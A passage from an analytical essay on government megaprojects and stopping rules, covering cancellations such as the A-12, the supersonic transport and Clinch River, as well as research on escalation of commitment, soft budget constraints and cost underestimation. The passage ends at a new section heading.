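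The Navy ended the contract for default, meaning that the contractors had failed to meet its terms, and demanded the return of $1.33 billion. The contractors answered that Cheney, not the Navy, had cancelled the programme, and that the government therefore owed them more than $1 billion. The Department of Justice's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running "A-12" Litigation* records five trials and three appeals, including one to the Supreme Court. The two sides settled after 23 years. The companies paid no cash but gave the Navy aircraft and services worth $400 million, about 30 per cent of its original demand.

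A default clause is a kind of stopping criterion, but here it mainly affected who would pay. Few officials would want to repeat the litigation, though Ray Mabus, then Secretary of the Navy, said in the Department of Justice's settlement announcement that it had saved the Navy billions.

### Votes on the budget

The American supersonic transport was a rival to Concorde. In 1963 the government agreed to pay 75 per cent of its development cost, up to a ceiling of $750 million. The bill eventually came to about $1 billion, so the ceiling did not stop the project. In 1969 a scientific panel advised President Nixon to withdraw government support, but he continued it.

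Congress ended the supersonic transport (SST) project in March 1971. The League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971) records that the House deleted $134 million for two prototypes. Six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money. Opponents had campaigned largely on noise, pollution and cost, and did not need to show that the project had breached any preset criterion. Time's *How the SST Died* describes how hard Nixon fought for the aircraft. He wrote to Senator Margaret Chase Smith that he was "pleased" to save a naval shipyard on the border of her state, and she showed the letter to reporters.

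The Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee took much longer to end. A breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, which seemed valuable in the 1960s, when planners expected electricity demand to soar and uranium to run short. Neither expectation still looked right by 1975. The League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1975) and the group's scorecards for 1977, 1981, 1982 and 1983 record these votes:

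| Vote | Proposal | For the reactor | Against it | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, 1975 | Delete construction money | 227 | 136 | 37% |
| House, 1977 | Pay only to close the project | 246 | 162 | 40% |
| Senate, 1981 | Halve the year's money | 48 | 46 | 49% |
| Senate, 1982 | Restore money the House had removed | 49 | 48 | 49% |
| Senate, 1983 | End the project | 40 | 56 | 58% |

The proposals differed, so the last column is only a rough guide to opinion. It does suggest that opposition grew gradually and that no single event turned Congress against the reactor.

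President Carter had authority and no past stake in the Clinch River breeder reactor, but unlike Cheney, who could cancel an aircraft himself, he needed Congress to stop providing the money. In his statement *Clinch River Breeder Reactor*, he called the project "premature, technically outmoded, and unnecessary" and complained that the government still had to spend $15 million a month on it.

The House also rejected a cost rule for Clinch River, by 206 votes to 196. The project's estimated cost had risen from $500 million in 1972 to $2.2 billion in 1977, while industry's share stayed at $250 million. The League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor II* (1977) describes the proposed rule, under which the government would pay no more than half of any overrun above $2.5 billion. The rule would have given the companies a reason to want the project to end, though it would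 not have ended it automatically.

In *Risks and Benefits of Building the SSC* (1988), the Congressional Budget Office examined the risk of cost overruns on the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, by comparing the plan with earlier accelerators whose costs had grown. It gave Congress several options, including deferring the decision. Congress went ahead, then ended the project in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion. As with the supersonic transport, opponents did not need the project to breach a formal stopping criterion. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the opposition in the House, called the collider "good science" but not "affordable science", according to the American Institute of Physics.

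The space station had also become far more expensive than planned, but it survived a House vote in June 1993 by 216 to 215. The House voted against the collider by almost two to one. One explanation is that the station's contracts reached many more states, while most of the collider's jobs were in Texas. The station also had foreign partners who had already committed money. These differences probably mattered, but one member switching sides could have reversed the station vote.

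### Changes of policy

NASA's Constellation programme to return astronauts to the Moon ended in 2010, after NASA had spent about $9 billion. In 2009, a review committee had reported that the programme could not meet its goals on its expected budget. President Obama proposed cancelling it, and Congress agreed. But Congress continued part of the work through the Space Launch System and Orion, which made the cancellation easier to accept for members whose districts depended on the programme.

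In 2026 another change of space policy ended or repurposed several parts of the Artemis programme, including a more powerful upper stage for the Moon rocket, the stage's adapter, a second launch tower and a living module for the planned lunar station. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* reports that the combined value of the contracts had risen from $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion and that delivery had slipped by up to seven years. The auditors expected further overruns and delays if the work had continued.

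NASA stopped work on these systems because its plan for reaching the Moon had changed, not because their costs had doubled. Their poor performance presumably made the new plan more attractive. NASA's 30 per cent rule does not apply to contract values, so the doubling alone did not put any programme in breach.

### How long did it take?

| Programme | Money spent | First clear warning to end | Written criterion |
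|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeant York | $1.8 billion | 1980 to 1985 | Congress required certification of performance |
| A-12 | At least $1.33 billion | 1990 to 1991 | Default under the contract |
| Supersonic transport | About $1 billion | 1969 to 1971 | Spending ceiling, which did not stop it |
| Clinch River | Over $1 billion | 1975 to 1983 | None; House rejected a cost rule |
| Super Collider | About $2 billion | 1988 to 1993 | None cited |
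| Constellation | About $9 billion | 2009 to 2010 | None cited |
| Artemis systems | Contracts worth $5.9 billion | 2022 to 2026, for the launch tower | None cited |

The delays from warning to cancellation range from about a year to eight years. The dates of the warnings are debatable, since people inside the A-12 programme knew of its problems well before the press did, and each of the others had doubters from the start. But the two shortest delays came when a Secretary or a president who had not started the programme decided to end it. Ending Clinch River, which took the longest, required a majority to change its mind while work continued and contractors were still being paid.

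Delay is expensive mainly because the government keeps signing contracts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) says that the Pentagon's programmes often "fail slow", while successful companies review the case for a product at least every six months and make their largest investments only once they have a proven design. The Navy, however, ordered six Constellation-class frigates (unrelated to the NASA programme) for more than $3.4 billion before finishing the design, and in November 2025 announced that it would stop work on four of them.

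### Why contracts protect failing programmes

*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) is the best-known study of this problem. "Pork barrel" is American slang for public spending that politicians want because it benefits their own districts. The book gives detailed histories of six federal programmes: the supersonic transport, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. It compares the economic case for each with the political incentives of the officials who could continue or end it, and analyses how members of Congress voted.

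Linda Cohen did not count a programme as a failure just because it produced nothing that sold. In an interview with Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, she said that a research programme buys information about whether something will work. It fails if the government learns that it probably won't and carries on regardless. Four of the six failed by that standard. (The satellites and solar cells were the exceptions.)

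According to Cohen, the government should have gone back to small-scale research in the mid-1970s. Instead it kept trying to build the Clinch River reactor and cut research to help pay for it. The reactor's subcontracts were spread across the country, so members of Congress far from Tennessee had jobs to protect.

Before a programme starts, its jobs are only a promise, and members of Congress pay more attention to whether it is worth the money. Once people have those jobs, cancelling the programme means taking them away. The American Prospect concludes from this that Congress should settle the rules for stopping a programme before spending anything on it.

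However, the voting data suggest that local spending gives the most political protection to medium-sized projects, which are big enough to matter to a district but not big enough to become a national argument. Members seem to mostly ignore local benefits when these are small. Very large projects attract so much attention that party and ideology matter more than local jobs.

Politics can also end good programmes. *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era* (Noll, 2003) argues that the satellite and solar programmes had been quite successful but the government cancelled them too early. Both had backed several competing approaches, and some companies began to lose. The synthetic fuels programme went ahead even though official studies projected losses of billions of dollars, according to a passage from Cohen and Noll quoted by the Cato Institute. Cancelling more programmes would therefore not necessarily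 be an improvement unless governments also got better at choosing which ones to cancel.

### What 58 cancellations have in common

McNicol's study covers only weapons, but it includes both surviving and cancelled programmes. It counts a programme as cancelled if it produced no complete units, or only units for testing and development. Half of the cancellations came within 4.8 years of the start of full development, though one came after more than 19 years.

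The clearest pattern is that cancellations cluster when budgets fall. Between fiscal years 1986 and 1994, the Pentagon's budget for buying equipment fell by almost two-thirds after inflation, and the government cancelled 21 programmes. It cancelled another 11 between 2009 and 2013, when the budget fell again. Cancellations averaged 2.3 a year over those 14 years, compared with 0.7 a year (26 in total) over the other 38. McNicol calculates that a cluster as large as the one in 1986–1994 would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

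The connection with cost growth is much weaker. Of 156 programmes that finished, 43 had unit cost growth of at least 50 per cent, after adjusting for changes in the number of units. Of the 25 cancelled programmes with usable figures, ten had growth that high. If these samples are typical, the government cancelled about 25 per cent of the programmes with high cost growth and 16 per cent of the rest. The difference is in the expected direction, but the samples are too small to rule out chance. The figures also leave out some cost growth in the cancelled programmes, because the last cost reports came before those programmes ended.

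McNicol (2018), in *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, estimates that the Pentagon's 1969 procurement reforms cut average growth in unit cost from about 74 per cent to 37 per cent. The cancellation rate did not fall afterwards, which suggests that overruns were not the main reason for cancellations, although the pre-reform group contains only 24 programmes.

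A smaller budget may determine how many programmes are stopped, but their performance and usefulness still help determine which ones. The end of the Cold War, for example, both reduced the budget and removed the need for some nuclear missiles. A shortage of money also made it harder for NASA to tolerate the overrun on VIPER, its lunar rover.

### Are the famous cases misleading?

The seven cases in the table are famous partly because they make good stories, and every one of them ended. Nobody can use them to estimate how often a failed test or a new Secretary ends a programme, because the list leaves out all the programmes that failed tests and continued. It also gives Congress too much credit. Three of the seven ended in budget votes, but McNicol attributes only 10 of the 58 weapons cancellations to Congress. The military services initiated 21, the Secretary of Defense's office 23 and the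 White House four. (These labels are approximate, because a service may cancel a programme when it expects someone above it to do so anyway.)

These few cases are enough to show that governments can stop large programmes without a numerical threshold, even after spending billions of dollars. McNicol's larger sample also supports the claims that, at least for American weapons, cancellations cluster when budgets fall and most programmes with very high cost growth survive.

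The evidence on new officials is more ambiguous. Robert Gates, who became Secretary of Defense in December 2006, initiated at least four of the seven cancellations that official reports credit to a Secretary. But budgets were falling after 2008, during much of his time in office, so it is hard to tell how much was due to Gates. The stellarator at Princeton ended because an official who had overseen the project for years refused to approve a new baseline, so a newcomer isn't always necessary.

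The delays are the least reliable part of the comparison. Once a programme has ended, anyone can easily find an old report that predicted trouble and count the years from there. Auditors issue similar warnings about many programmes that later work. If the government had closed the National Ignition Facility in 2016, its critics' early warnings would now look like the start of a long, wasteful delay.

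## Why do programmes continue after crossing their limits?

Many programmes continue because officials discover the overrun late, when finishing costs less than the result is worth. A waiver can then be sensible even if the programme should never have started. But contractors and officials can expect such waivers, which encourages them to propose weak programmes and underestimate the cost. Some leaders also defend a programme because they started it. And often there is no alternative when a programme crosses its limit.

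### Counting only what remains

Suppose a programme will bring benefits worth 12, and the government approves it at an expected cost of 10. The true cost is 15, so the government would have rejected the programme if it had known. Whether it should continue once it finds out depends on how much it has already spent.

| Spent when the overrun comes to light | Still to spend | Gain from finishing | Result of the whole project |
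|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | –1 | –3 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | –3 |
| 8 | 7 | +5 | –3 |

Suppose a project has a true cost of 15 and a benefit of 12. Finishing it loses 3 overall, however much the government has already spent. Stopping after spending 8 loses all 8, so finishing is then better by 5. Finishing becomes the better choice once spending passes 3, a fifth of the true cost. After that, an official who compares the remaining cost with the benefit will waive the limit, and will be right to do so on that day's figures.

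A ceiling on money already spent can take effect so late that finishing is worth more than stopping. Suppose a programme will cost 15 in total and yield a benefit of 12. If the ceiling is 12, the programme reaches it with only 3 left to pay, so finishing gains 9. The ceiling on the American supersonic transport and Congress's cap on the Webb telescope were both of this kind. The Nunn-McCurdy Act and NASA's 30 per cent rule use forecast costs, so a programme can breach them much earlier, provided somebody makes an honest forecast.

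If this explanation is right, breaches should end young programmes but not old ones. The weapons cancellations in McNicol's study did tend to come early, though few of them had much to do with a breach. VIPER is evidence against the explanation, since NASA cancelled the rover after building it. But NASA was so short of money that finishing VIPER would have disrupted other missions. If every unit spent on finishing a programme means losing two units of benefit elsewhere, spending the remaining 7 in the example loses 14, and the government should stop. This may partly explain why cancellations cluster when budgets fall.

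Go-forward reasoning can fail because the estimate of the remaining cost often comes from the people who got the first estimate wrong. Suppose the government spends the remaining 7, then learns that it needs another 7. The calculation is the same as before, so it continues. It has then paid 22 for something worth 12, though every decision after the first looked correct. The remedy is better measurement. Once the Air Force measured ECSS properly, go-forward reasoning favoured stopping.

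### Why a promise to stop is hard to keep

Even a government with perfect estimates would have trouble keeping its promise. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic account of *time inconsistency*, in which the best plan today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, although nobody's goals have changed.

One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer nobody to build there, and it could announce that it will never pay for flood protection. But once the houses exist, dams and levees are worth their cost. People know this, so they build, and the government then protects them. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense.

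In the mathematical version, the builders' first decision, *x*₁, depends on the later policy they expect, *π*₂. A government that waits to choose *π*₂ treats *x*₁ as settled, whereas one that could bind itself at the start would also count the effect of *π*₂ on *x*₁. The two approaches lead to the same policy only if that effect is zero or makes no difference to society's welfare. Kydland and Prescott stress that the government that waits considers the entire future at each step, so it is not short-sighted. But it has no reason to consider how expectations of its choice affected people's earlier decisions.

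Contractors and military services are in the builders' position. In the worked example, an official who refuses to finish a project after spending 8 gives up a gain of 5 but saves 3 for each similar project that the refusal deters. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if it deters at least two projects. But the official has to answer for the abandoned programme now, while the savings come later, from projects that nobody proposed.

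### How waivers attract bad projects

The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term *soft budget constraint* after studying socialist economies, where firms expected the state to cover their losses. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) defines it as a situation in which an enterprise can extract more money later than its funder would have thought efficient at the start.

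Ideology or fear of unemployment might explain why a state rescues failing firms. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a funder interested only in profit can end up in the same position. Their model runs as follows, with illustrative numbers:

1. A good project needs one unit of money and returns more than one. A poor project needs two units and returns 1.5. The manager knows which kind it is, but the funder does not.
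2. The manager benefits personally from a finished project and suffers if the funder stops it halfway.
3. The funder pays the first unit and then discovers that the project is poor.
4. The first unit is gone, and a second will bring in 1.5. The funder pays it, although the project as a whole loses 0.5.
5. Managers of poor projects foresee this and apply for money. If they expected a refusal, they would stay away.

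Most of the damage happens at the application stage, because a funder that cannot refuse a second payment attracts projects it would have rejected if it had known what they were.

Dewatripont and Maskin's solution makes the threat to stop credible by making poor projects less worth finishing. They divide the money between two banks with one unit each, so the first bank needs the second to complete a poor project. The second bank wants a share of the return but cannot observe how carefully the first has supervised the work. Because the first bank has to give up part of the return, it supervises less, and the project's value falls, say to 0.9. That is less than the one unit needed to finish, so nobody will pay it, and managers of poor projects stop applying.

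The drawback is that small banks may not fund excellent but slow projects to completion, so capable managers choose quick projects with modest returns instead. A funder of this kind would probably have stopped funding the National Ignition Facility in 2012.

Congress resembles the single large bank in the model because it can nearly always find the money for a second payment. A shrinking defence budget makes Congress more like a small bank. The model fits the extra cancellations in years when the budget shrinks, but so does the simpler explanation that a government with less money buys less. Maskin acknowledges that these models assume, without explaining why, that a funder cannot earn a reputation for toughness. A better test would be whether weak proposals become rarer after a funder has refused a few.

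A sole supplier can cause a similar problem. Maskin describes a model by Ilya Segal in which a monopolist could make a free investment that cuts its costs. Suppose the firm would earn 2 if it invested and lose 1 if it didn't. Its product is worth 10 to the public, so the government would pay to keep it going even at a loss. If the firm can bargain for half of that 10, it finishes with 4 after covering its loss, so it is better off not investing. The government would not need to rescue any particular firm if many were competing, but big weapons programmes often have a single contractor by the time they breach their limits.

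### Low first estimates

How often a programme crosses its limit depends heavily on the first estimate. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final construction costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates available when governments decided to build. Costs exceeded estimates in 86 per cent of projects. The average overrun was 28 per cent overall, 45 per cent for railways, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 per cent for roads.

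If weapons programmes overran their budgets as much as the projects Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied, the average one would pass the Pentagon's 25 per cent threshold for a critical breach. Officials learn little from a breach that is normal for such programmes, and may come to treat it as routine. The comparison is loose, because the Pentagon measures cost per unit. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues also reviewed several hundred other projects, including weapons, aircraft and computer systems, and found that planners underestimated their costs at least as much. Concorde, for example, cost about twelve times what was predicted.

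"Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?" (2002) concluded that lying best explained cost overruns. It argued that honest errors should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as estimators gain experience, but overruns were no smaller than they had been 70 years earlier. It rejected optimism as the main cause because a whole profession was unlikely to go on deceiving itself for so long. It also drew on interviews by Martin Wachs, in which American transit planners admitted to having "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. The paper did not claim final proof, since its cost data did not record the forecasters' intentions.

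Some insiders have been frank that the soft budget constraint can be a deliberate strategy. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) quotes Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, on an overrun of about $300 million at the city's new transit terminal. Brown wrote that the first budget for such a project is "really just a down payment", and that the idea was to dig a hole so big that the city had to find the money to fill it.

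Critics object to measuring cost overruns from the estimate made at the decision to build, because that estimate is bound to be rough and the project often changes afterwards. The Los Angeles Blue Line, for example, gained safer crossings and better pavements, so its final cost was for a different railway from the one estimated. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that governments decide on the basis of the early estimate, and that promoters often leave out safety and environmental costs that they later have to add. This justifies measuring from that date, but it doesn't show that promoters left the costs out on purpose in any particular case.

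The argument from one-sided errors also has a problem, because honest estimates can produce such errors when governments choose the projects that look cheap. Ten proposals might each cost £100 million, with honest estimators putting five at £80 million and five at £120 million. If the government approves the five with low estimates, all five overrun by 25 per cent, even though the errors across the ten were balanced. Experience would not necessarily correct this, because the government never builds the projects with high estimates. Flyvbjerg describes much the same selection, which he calls "survival of the unfittest", but thinks that manipulated estimates drive it. Selection among honest estimates would have to be strong to produce overruns in 86 per cent of projects, so it is probably only part of the explanation.

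Flyvbjerg later gave psychology a larger role. His *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that deliberate misrepresentation dominates in big, politically important projects, but that honest bias is probably present too. The two problems need different remedies. Estimators who are merely too hopeful can correct their figures by looking at how similar projects turned out. Those who lowball on purpose already know their figures are too low, and will stop only if they are penalised. They also expect the project to exceed its limit and are counting on a waiver.

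### Defending past decisions

*Escalation of commitment* is the first explanation here that depends on people caring about money already spent. They put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in. Psychologists have mostly studied this in laboratories, but Jerry Ross and Barry Staw looked for it in organisations.

Ross and Staw's *Expo 86* (1986) examines a world's fair in Vancouver. The expected loss rose from $6 million in 1978 to over $300 million in 1985, but the government of British Columbia remained committed throughout. Ross and Staw think its reasons changed, according to Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues in *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*. At first the fair looked like a good investment. Then the province's premier, William Bennett, staked his career on it. By the end, interest groups and the cost of stopping would have kept it going even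 without him. If they are right, replacing the leader should work best fairly early, before too many other people depend on the project.

It is debatable whether Expo 86 was failing at all. Bennett told Radzicki and colleagues that the fair was meant to attract tourists and trade, draw attention to the province and develop the site, so an operating loss did not make it a mistake. In *A theoretical evaluation and empirical investigation into explanations for the escalation of commitment phenomenon*, Donohue (2006) reports that studies of the fair's social costs and benefits found it had achieved its urban development aims. But the Los Angeles Times' *Expo '86* reported just after the fair closed that hopes for the economy were fading fast. Bennett also gave his explanation afterwards, and a politician justifying an expensive decision would be expected to say something similar.

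The Shoreham nuclear plant in New York is harder to defend. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) traces its cost from $75 million in 1966 to over $5 billion 23 years later. The Long Island Lighting Company abandoned the plant under an agreement with New York State before it began operating. But Ross and Staw chose both cases because spending had escalated, so the cases don't show how common such escalation is.

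Company mergers give cleaner evidence. When a buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares, stock market movements can change the price between the binding agreement and the completion of the deal. Some buyers therefore pay more than they expected for reasons unrelated to the business they are buying. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) found that buyers were 8 to 9 per cent less likely to sell the business later when this cost shock was fairly high (the 75th percentile) than when it was fairly low (the 25th). The effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who had made the deal was still in charge.

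So sunk costs do affect large organisations, and a new leader helps to counter them, which fits Cheney's quick cancellation of the A-12. But an effect of this size would explain only a small part of a record in which more than nine in ten critical breaches did not lead to termination, although governments may be worse than companies. Other apparent cases of escalation have also proved weaker when re-examined. In *The econometrics and behavioral economics of escalation of commitment*, Camerer and Weber (1998) revisited evidence that American basketball teams stick too long with players in whom they have invested heavily. After testing more rational explanations, they still found escalation, but it was weaker and did not last as long.

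### The missing alternative

Certification requires that a weapon still be essential, and it usually is. The army still needs helicopters and the satellites still need a control system, however badly the programmes to build them have gone.

Certification also involves checking whether anything cheaper would do the job, which depends on what else the government has been funding. In the worked example, once the government has spent 8, finishing the programme gains 5. If a rival system could provide benefits of 10 for a further 4, it would gain 6, and the government should switch. If nobody has worked on the rival, it might cost 9 and gain only 1, so the government should continue the original programme, even though it is in just as much trouble as in the first case.

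Flyvbjerg lists early overcommitment to one concept as a typical feature of very large projects, and says it leaves the analysis of alternatives "weak or absent". If this is why programmes continue, they should end when a substitute becomes ready, whatever their costs at the time. OCX fits this well, since it continued after its breach and ended only once the upgraded old system could replace it. The Sergeant York gun was also easier to give up because the available weapons were nearly as good.

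Officials should be careful when comparing a programme with an alternative, though, because the programme's costs have already grown, while the alternative may still have the optimistic estimate of a new proposal. A government that always switched to the option with the lower estimate could easily replace one overrun with another.

### A broken promise or a lesson learned?

A government that waives its own limit may have learned something that makes the programme worth continuing, or it may simply be breaking its promise. One test is whether officials could have foreseen the reason for the waiver when they set the limit.

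In the worked example, the government would have a new reason to continue if it discovered that the benefit is 20 instead of 12. The Army learned something of this sort about Excalibur when it found that it needed far fewer shells. Discovering that the cost is 15 is not a new reason, because the government set the limit in case of such a discovery, and anyone could have calculated beforehand that finishing would still look worthwhile if the discovery came late.

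A rule can also anticipate some of what officials may learn later. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a binding rule may prescribe different responses to different circumstances, so an official who uses an exception already in the rule is still keeping the promise. Congress added such an exception in 2012, when it relaxed the consequences of a breach caused by a change in quantity.

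Old documents are probably the best evidence in a disputed case. If internal estimates already showed the higher cost when the programme won approval, its managers learned nothing from the overrun. The A-12's accurate set of books was evidence of this kind. Later costs also help, because officials who had honestly learned the true price would set new estimates that were too high about as often as too low. Many of the weapons programmes in GAO's count breached more than once, which suggests that many revised estimates were still too low, although changes in quantity caused some of the repeat breaches.

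If governments continue programmes past their limits because they have learned something new, they should also sometimes stop programmes that are still within their limits. American governments do, since many of the cancelled weapons in McNicol's study did not have very high cost growth. This makes it harder to dismiss every waiver as an excuse, but it doesn't show that any particular waiver was justified.

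A waiver can break a promise and still be the right decision. The certification of OCX was probably an example. The Pentagon had no replacement ready in 2016, but it could have foreseen in 2010 that it wouldn't have one unless it funded one.

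## Do people obey stopping rules they set in advance?

People do not reliably obey stopping rules they set in advance. In experiments with managers, setting their own stopping rule did little to make them drop a failing product, and some ignored the rule. Having someone else set the rule or giving the decision to a new person worked better, but later experiments have found situations in which these two remedies also fail.

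### Where the research started

In 1976 Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some students made the first investment themselves, and others took over after someone else had made it. Staw then told them how the investment had turned out and gave them more money to divide. Students whose own investment had failed put about 65 per cent of the new money into the same part of the company, more than any other group.

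Many later studies, but not all, found the same tendency. When Singer and Singer repeated the failure condition with 96 people in the mid-1980s, the average was only 46 per cent. *The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which Sleesman and colleagues concluded that self-justification, the wish to prove an earlier decision right, was a powerful cause of escalation.

Staw's students were not obviously making a mistake, since a struggling division may be the one that most needs money. Chip Heath complained in 1995 that researchers running such experiments had not told participants what further investment would cost and earn. Later researchers took more care to design experiments in which stopping was the right choice.

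### The failing valve

Much of the evidence on stopping rules comes from one business case. In it, a company spends $2.5 million on machinery to launch an improved emissions valve for trucks. Two years after the launch, the valve's market share is far below the forecast because of an unfixable production problem. The company can keep selling the valve, or drop it and sell the equipment for a guaranteed sum well above the expected profit from continuing.

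In *Stuck in the Past* (2006), Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin gave this version to MBA students and mid-level managers. Of the 130 whose answers they analysed, 68 kept the valve.

The remedies come from an earlier study of senior managers, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*. Between 45 and 100 per cent of these managers kept the product, depending on the condition, whereas all 20 academic experts who saw the same financial information dropped it. The study tested five aids:

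- information stressing the uncertainty and what could go wrong;
- information about what else the money could earn;
- a stopping rule that someone else had set before the launch;
- a stopping rule that the managers set for themselves before the launch;
- a new manager for the second decision.

Pala, Vriens and Vennix report in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* that a self-set rule and better information did not help much. A new manager and a rule set by someone else helped most.

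Pala and colleagues thought that information might be better at getting people to cut back on a failing strategy if it showed them why the strategy was failing. They asked students to invest up to €1 million in a supermarket chain's new strategy, then told them it was going badly. Students given no help cut their investment from about €774,000 to €624,000. Those given a diagram of how the main factors affected one another cut theirs to €433,000, and those given only a list of the factors cut theirs to €489,000. The differences between the groups were of borderline statistical significance, and average investment remained high in every group.

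### Self-set and imposed rules

An earlier experiment gave more support to self-set rules. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared six techniques. One of the three that worked best was having people write down minimum targets and accept that missing them would lead to a change of policy. The other two were making failure less threatening and telling people that they would be judged on how they made the decision rather than on its outcome. Listing the advantages and disadvantages of each option did not help.

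The two studies may disagree about self-set rules because they measured different things. Simonson and Staw measured how much money people put in after bad news, whereas the managers in the 1997 study had to choose whether to keep or drop a product. Someone who misses a self-set target can respond by spending less without giving up. Government reviewers often do something similar. TechStat reviewers, for example, shrank more computing projects than they ended.

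There is also some doubt about how well Simonson and Staw's results hold up. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021. They tested only two of the six techniques, judging people on how they decide and judging them on how the decision turns out. When they failed to reproduce the effects with materials close to the originals, they tried a stronger version, and FORRT records the replication as failed. They did not test the result on minimum targets, which is the main experimental support for setting one's own rule.

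Biyalogorsky and colleagues suggest why people might abandon their own rules. Before the launch and again after the bad news, they asked participants to rate the market and say how much each factor mattered to the valve's success. People who had started out optimistic judged the same news more favourably. They also gave a factor less weight if it turned out worse than they had expected, by roughly two points out of 100 for each point of disappointment on a nine-point scale. The new information did not justify this, since the analyst had said at the start that market share counted for 70 per cent of the outcome.

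A rule that sets a number in advance should prevent some of this, because nobody can decide later that market share was never very important. None of these experiments compared a numerical rule with a vague one, though, so the case for numbers is indirect. A number also does little good if the person applying it can waive it. Congress sets the thresholds in the Nunn-McCurdy Act, but the Secretary of Defense judges whether a programme that crosses them is essential and well managed. Optimism can distort those judgements, so the act may work more like a self-set rule than an imposed one.

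### Missing the limit by a little

Liang's two experiments, with 257 MBA students and a similar valve case, give less encouraging evidence about imposed rules. In the first, the company required a market share of at least 25 per cent, and the valve had 23.75 per cent after two years. In the second, students read that the company should end the project if the share was below 10 per cent, and it was 9.5 per cent. Other students saw the same results without any rule.

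| Share who kept the valve | With a rule | Without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, people who had launched it | 77% | 67% |
| First experiment, new deciders | 69% | 35% |
| Second experiment, people who had launched it | 65% | 60% |
| Second experiment, new deciders | 56% | 25% |

In all four groups that had a stopping rule, most people broke it. The rule made no significant difference to whether people who had launched the valve carried on. Among people new to the decision, it roughly doubled the share who carried on instead of reducing it.

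Liang's explanation is that people start treating the threshold as a goal in itself. The original goal for the valve was out of reach, but 25 per cent was close, and people try harder when they are close to a goal. Consistent with this, students who had a rule rated the results as less bad and the goal as more attainable.

A simpler possibility is that the students, as newcomers, inferred from the 25 per cent minimum that the company would have accepted 25 per cent, so 23.75 per cent couldn't be a disaster. That inference would be reasonable, but they then failed to apply the rule. Liang had no group that missed the threshold by a wide margin, so the experiments can't show whether closeness mattered. The rule in the 1997 study worked much better, perhaps because the managers missed it more clearly.

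Either explanation would be a problem for cost limits. If a programme becomes a candidate for termination at 25 per cent over its baseline, an overrun of 20 per cent may come to seem acceptable, and one of 27 per cent only slightly too high. But closeness to the limit cannot explain why the Pentagon certified Sentinel, whose cost had grown by 81 per cent.

### Does a new decider help?

The table's right-hand column is good evidence that, without a rule, new deciders stop sooner. In both experiments, they were far less likely to keep the valve than the people who had launched it.

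The benefit seems to depend on how the organisation treats failure. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, ran an experiment with 123 employees of an international engineering firm, all with managerial experience. The employees read that the firm had set aside $100,000 to win a sale and spent $60,000 of it, but would probably lose the customer to a competitor. They could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20 per cent chance of recovering the $100,000. That chance is worth only $20,000 on average, so stopping was the better choice.

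Half of the employees read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and half that a predecessor had. The researchers also varied whether the feedback praised or criticised the judgement behind the original decision. Five people did not answer. The others who chose to go on spending were:

| Feedback on the original decision | Responsible for it | New to it |
|---|---|---|
| Good judgement, bad result | 21 of 31 (68%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |
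| Poor judgement | 9 of 29 (31%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

New decision-makers were more likely to stop than the people responsible for the original decision only when the feedback excused that decision. When the feedback was critical, the people responsible were more likely to stop, although groups of about 30 are too small for that difference to be strong evidence. Dunegan and colleagues concluded that a firm might do better to keep the same manager and be blunt about the failure. This conflicts with Simonson and Staw's finding that people stop more readily when failure is less threatening. The wording of the two options also changed with the feedback, with one version referring to money saved and the other to a loss accepted, so criticism may not have caused the whole effect.

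A new decision-maker may also already have an opinion about the project. In the study by Biyalogorsky and colleagues, some participants only gave their views anonymously to a boss who made the launch decision, then worked on something else for two years. Those who had liked the valve at the start were as likely to keep it as the people who had launched it. Biyalogorsky and colleagues therefore recommend a decision-maker with no prior beliefs about the project, which is a much stricter requirement than a change of manager. It would exclude an official who has spent years in the same ministry reading hopeful briefings about a programme.

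However, they go a little too far in concluding that responsibility has no important effect of its own. Being responsible multiplied the odds of keeping the valve by about 2.3, and still by about 2.2 after they allowed for people's beliefs about the valve. The second estimate was just no longer precise enough to be statistically significant.

It may sometimes even be better to keep the original decision-maker. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented the first decision as a *real option*, a first step that leaves the company free to expand or withdraw once it learns more. People who had made the first decision this way took later bad news more seriously and escalated less. A government could try this by approving a programme as a test of one uncertainty, such as whether a laser can ignite fuel, and naming in advance the result that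 would count against it.

### Stopping too early

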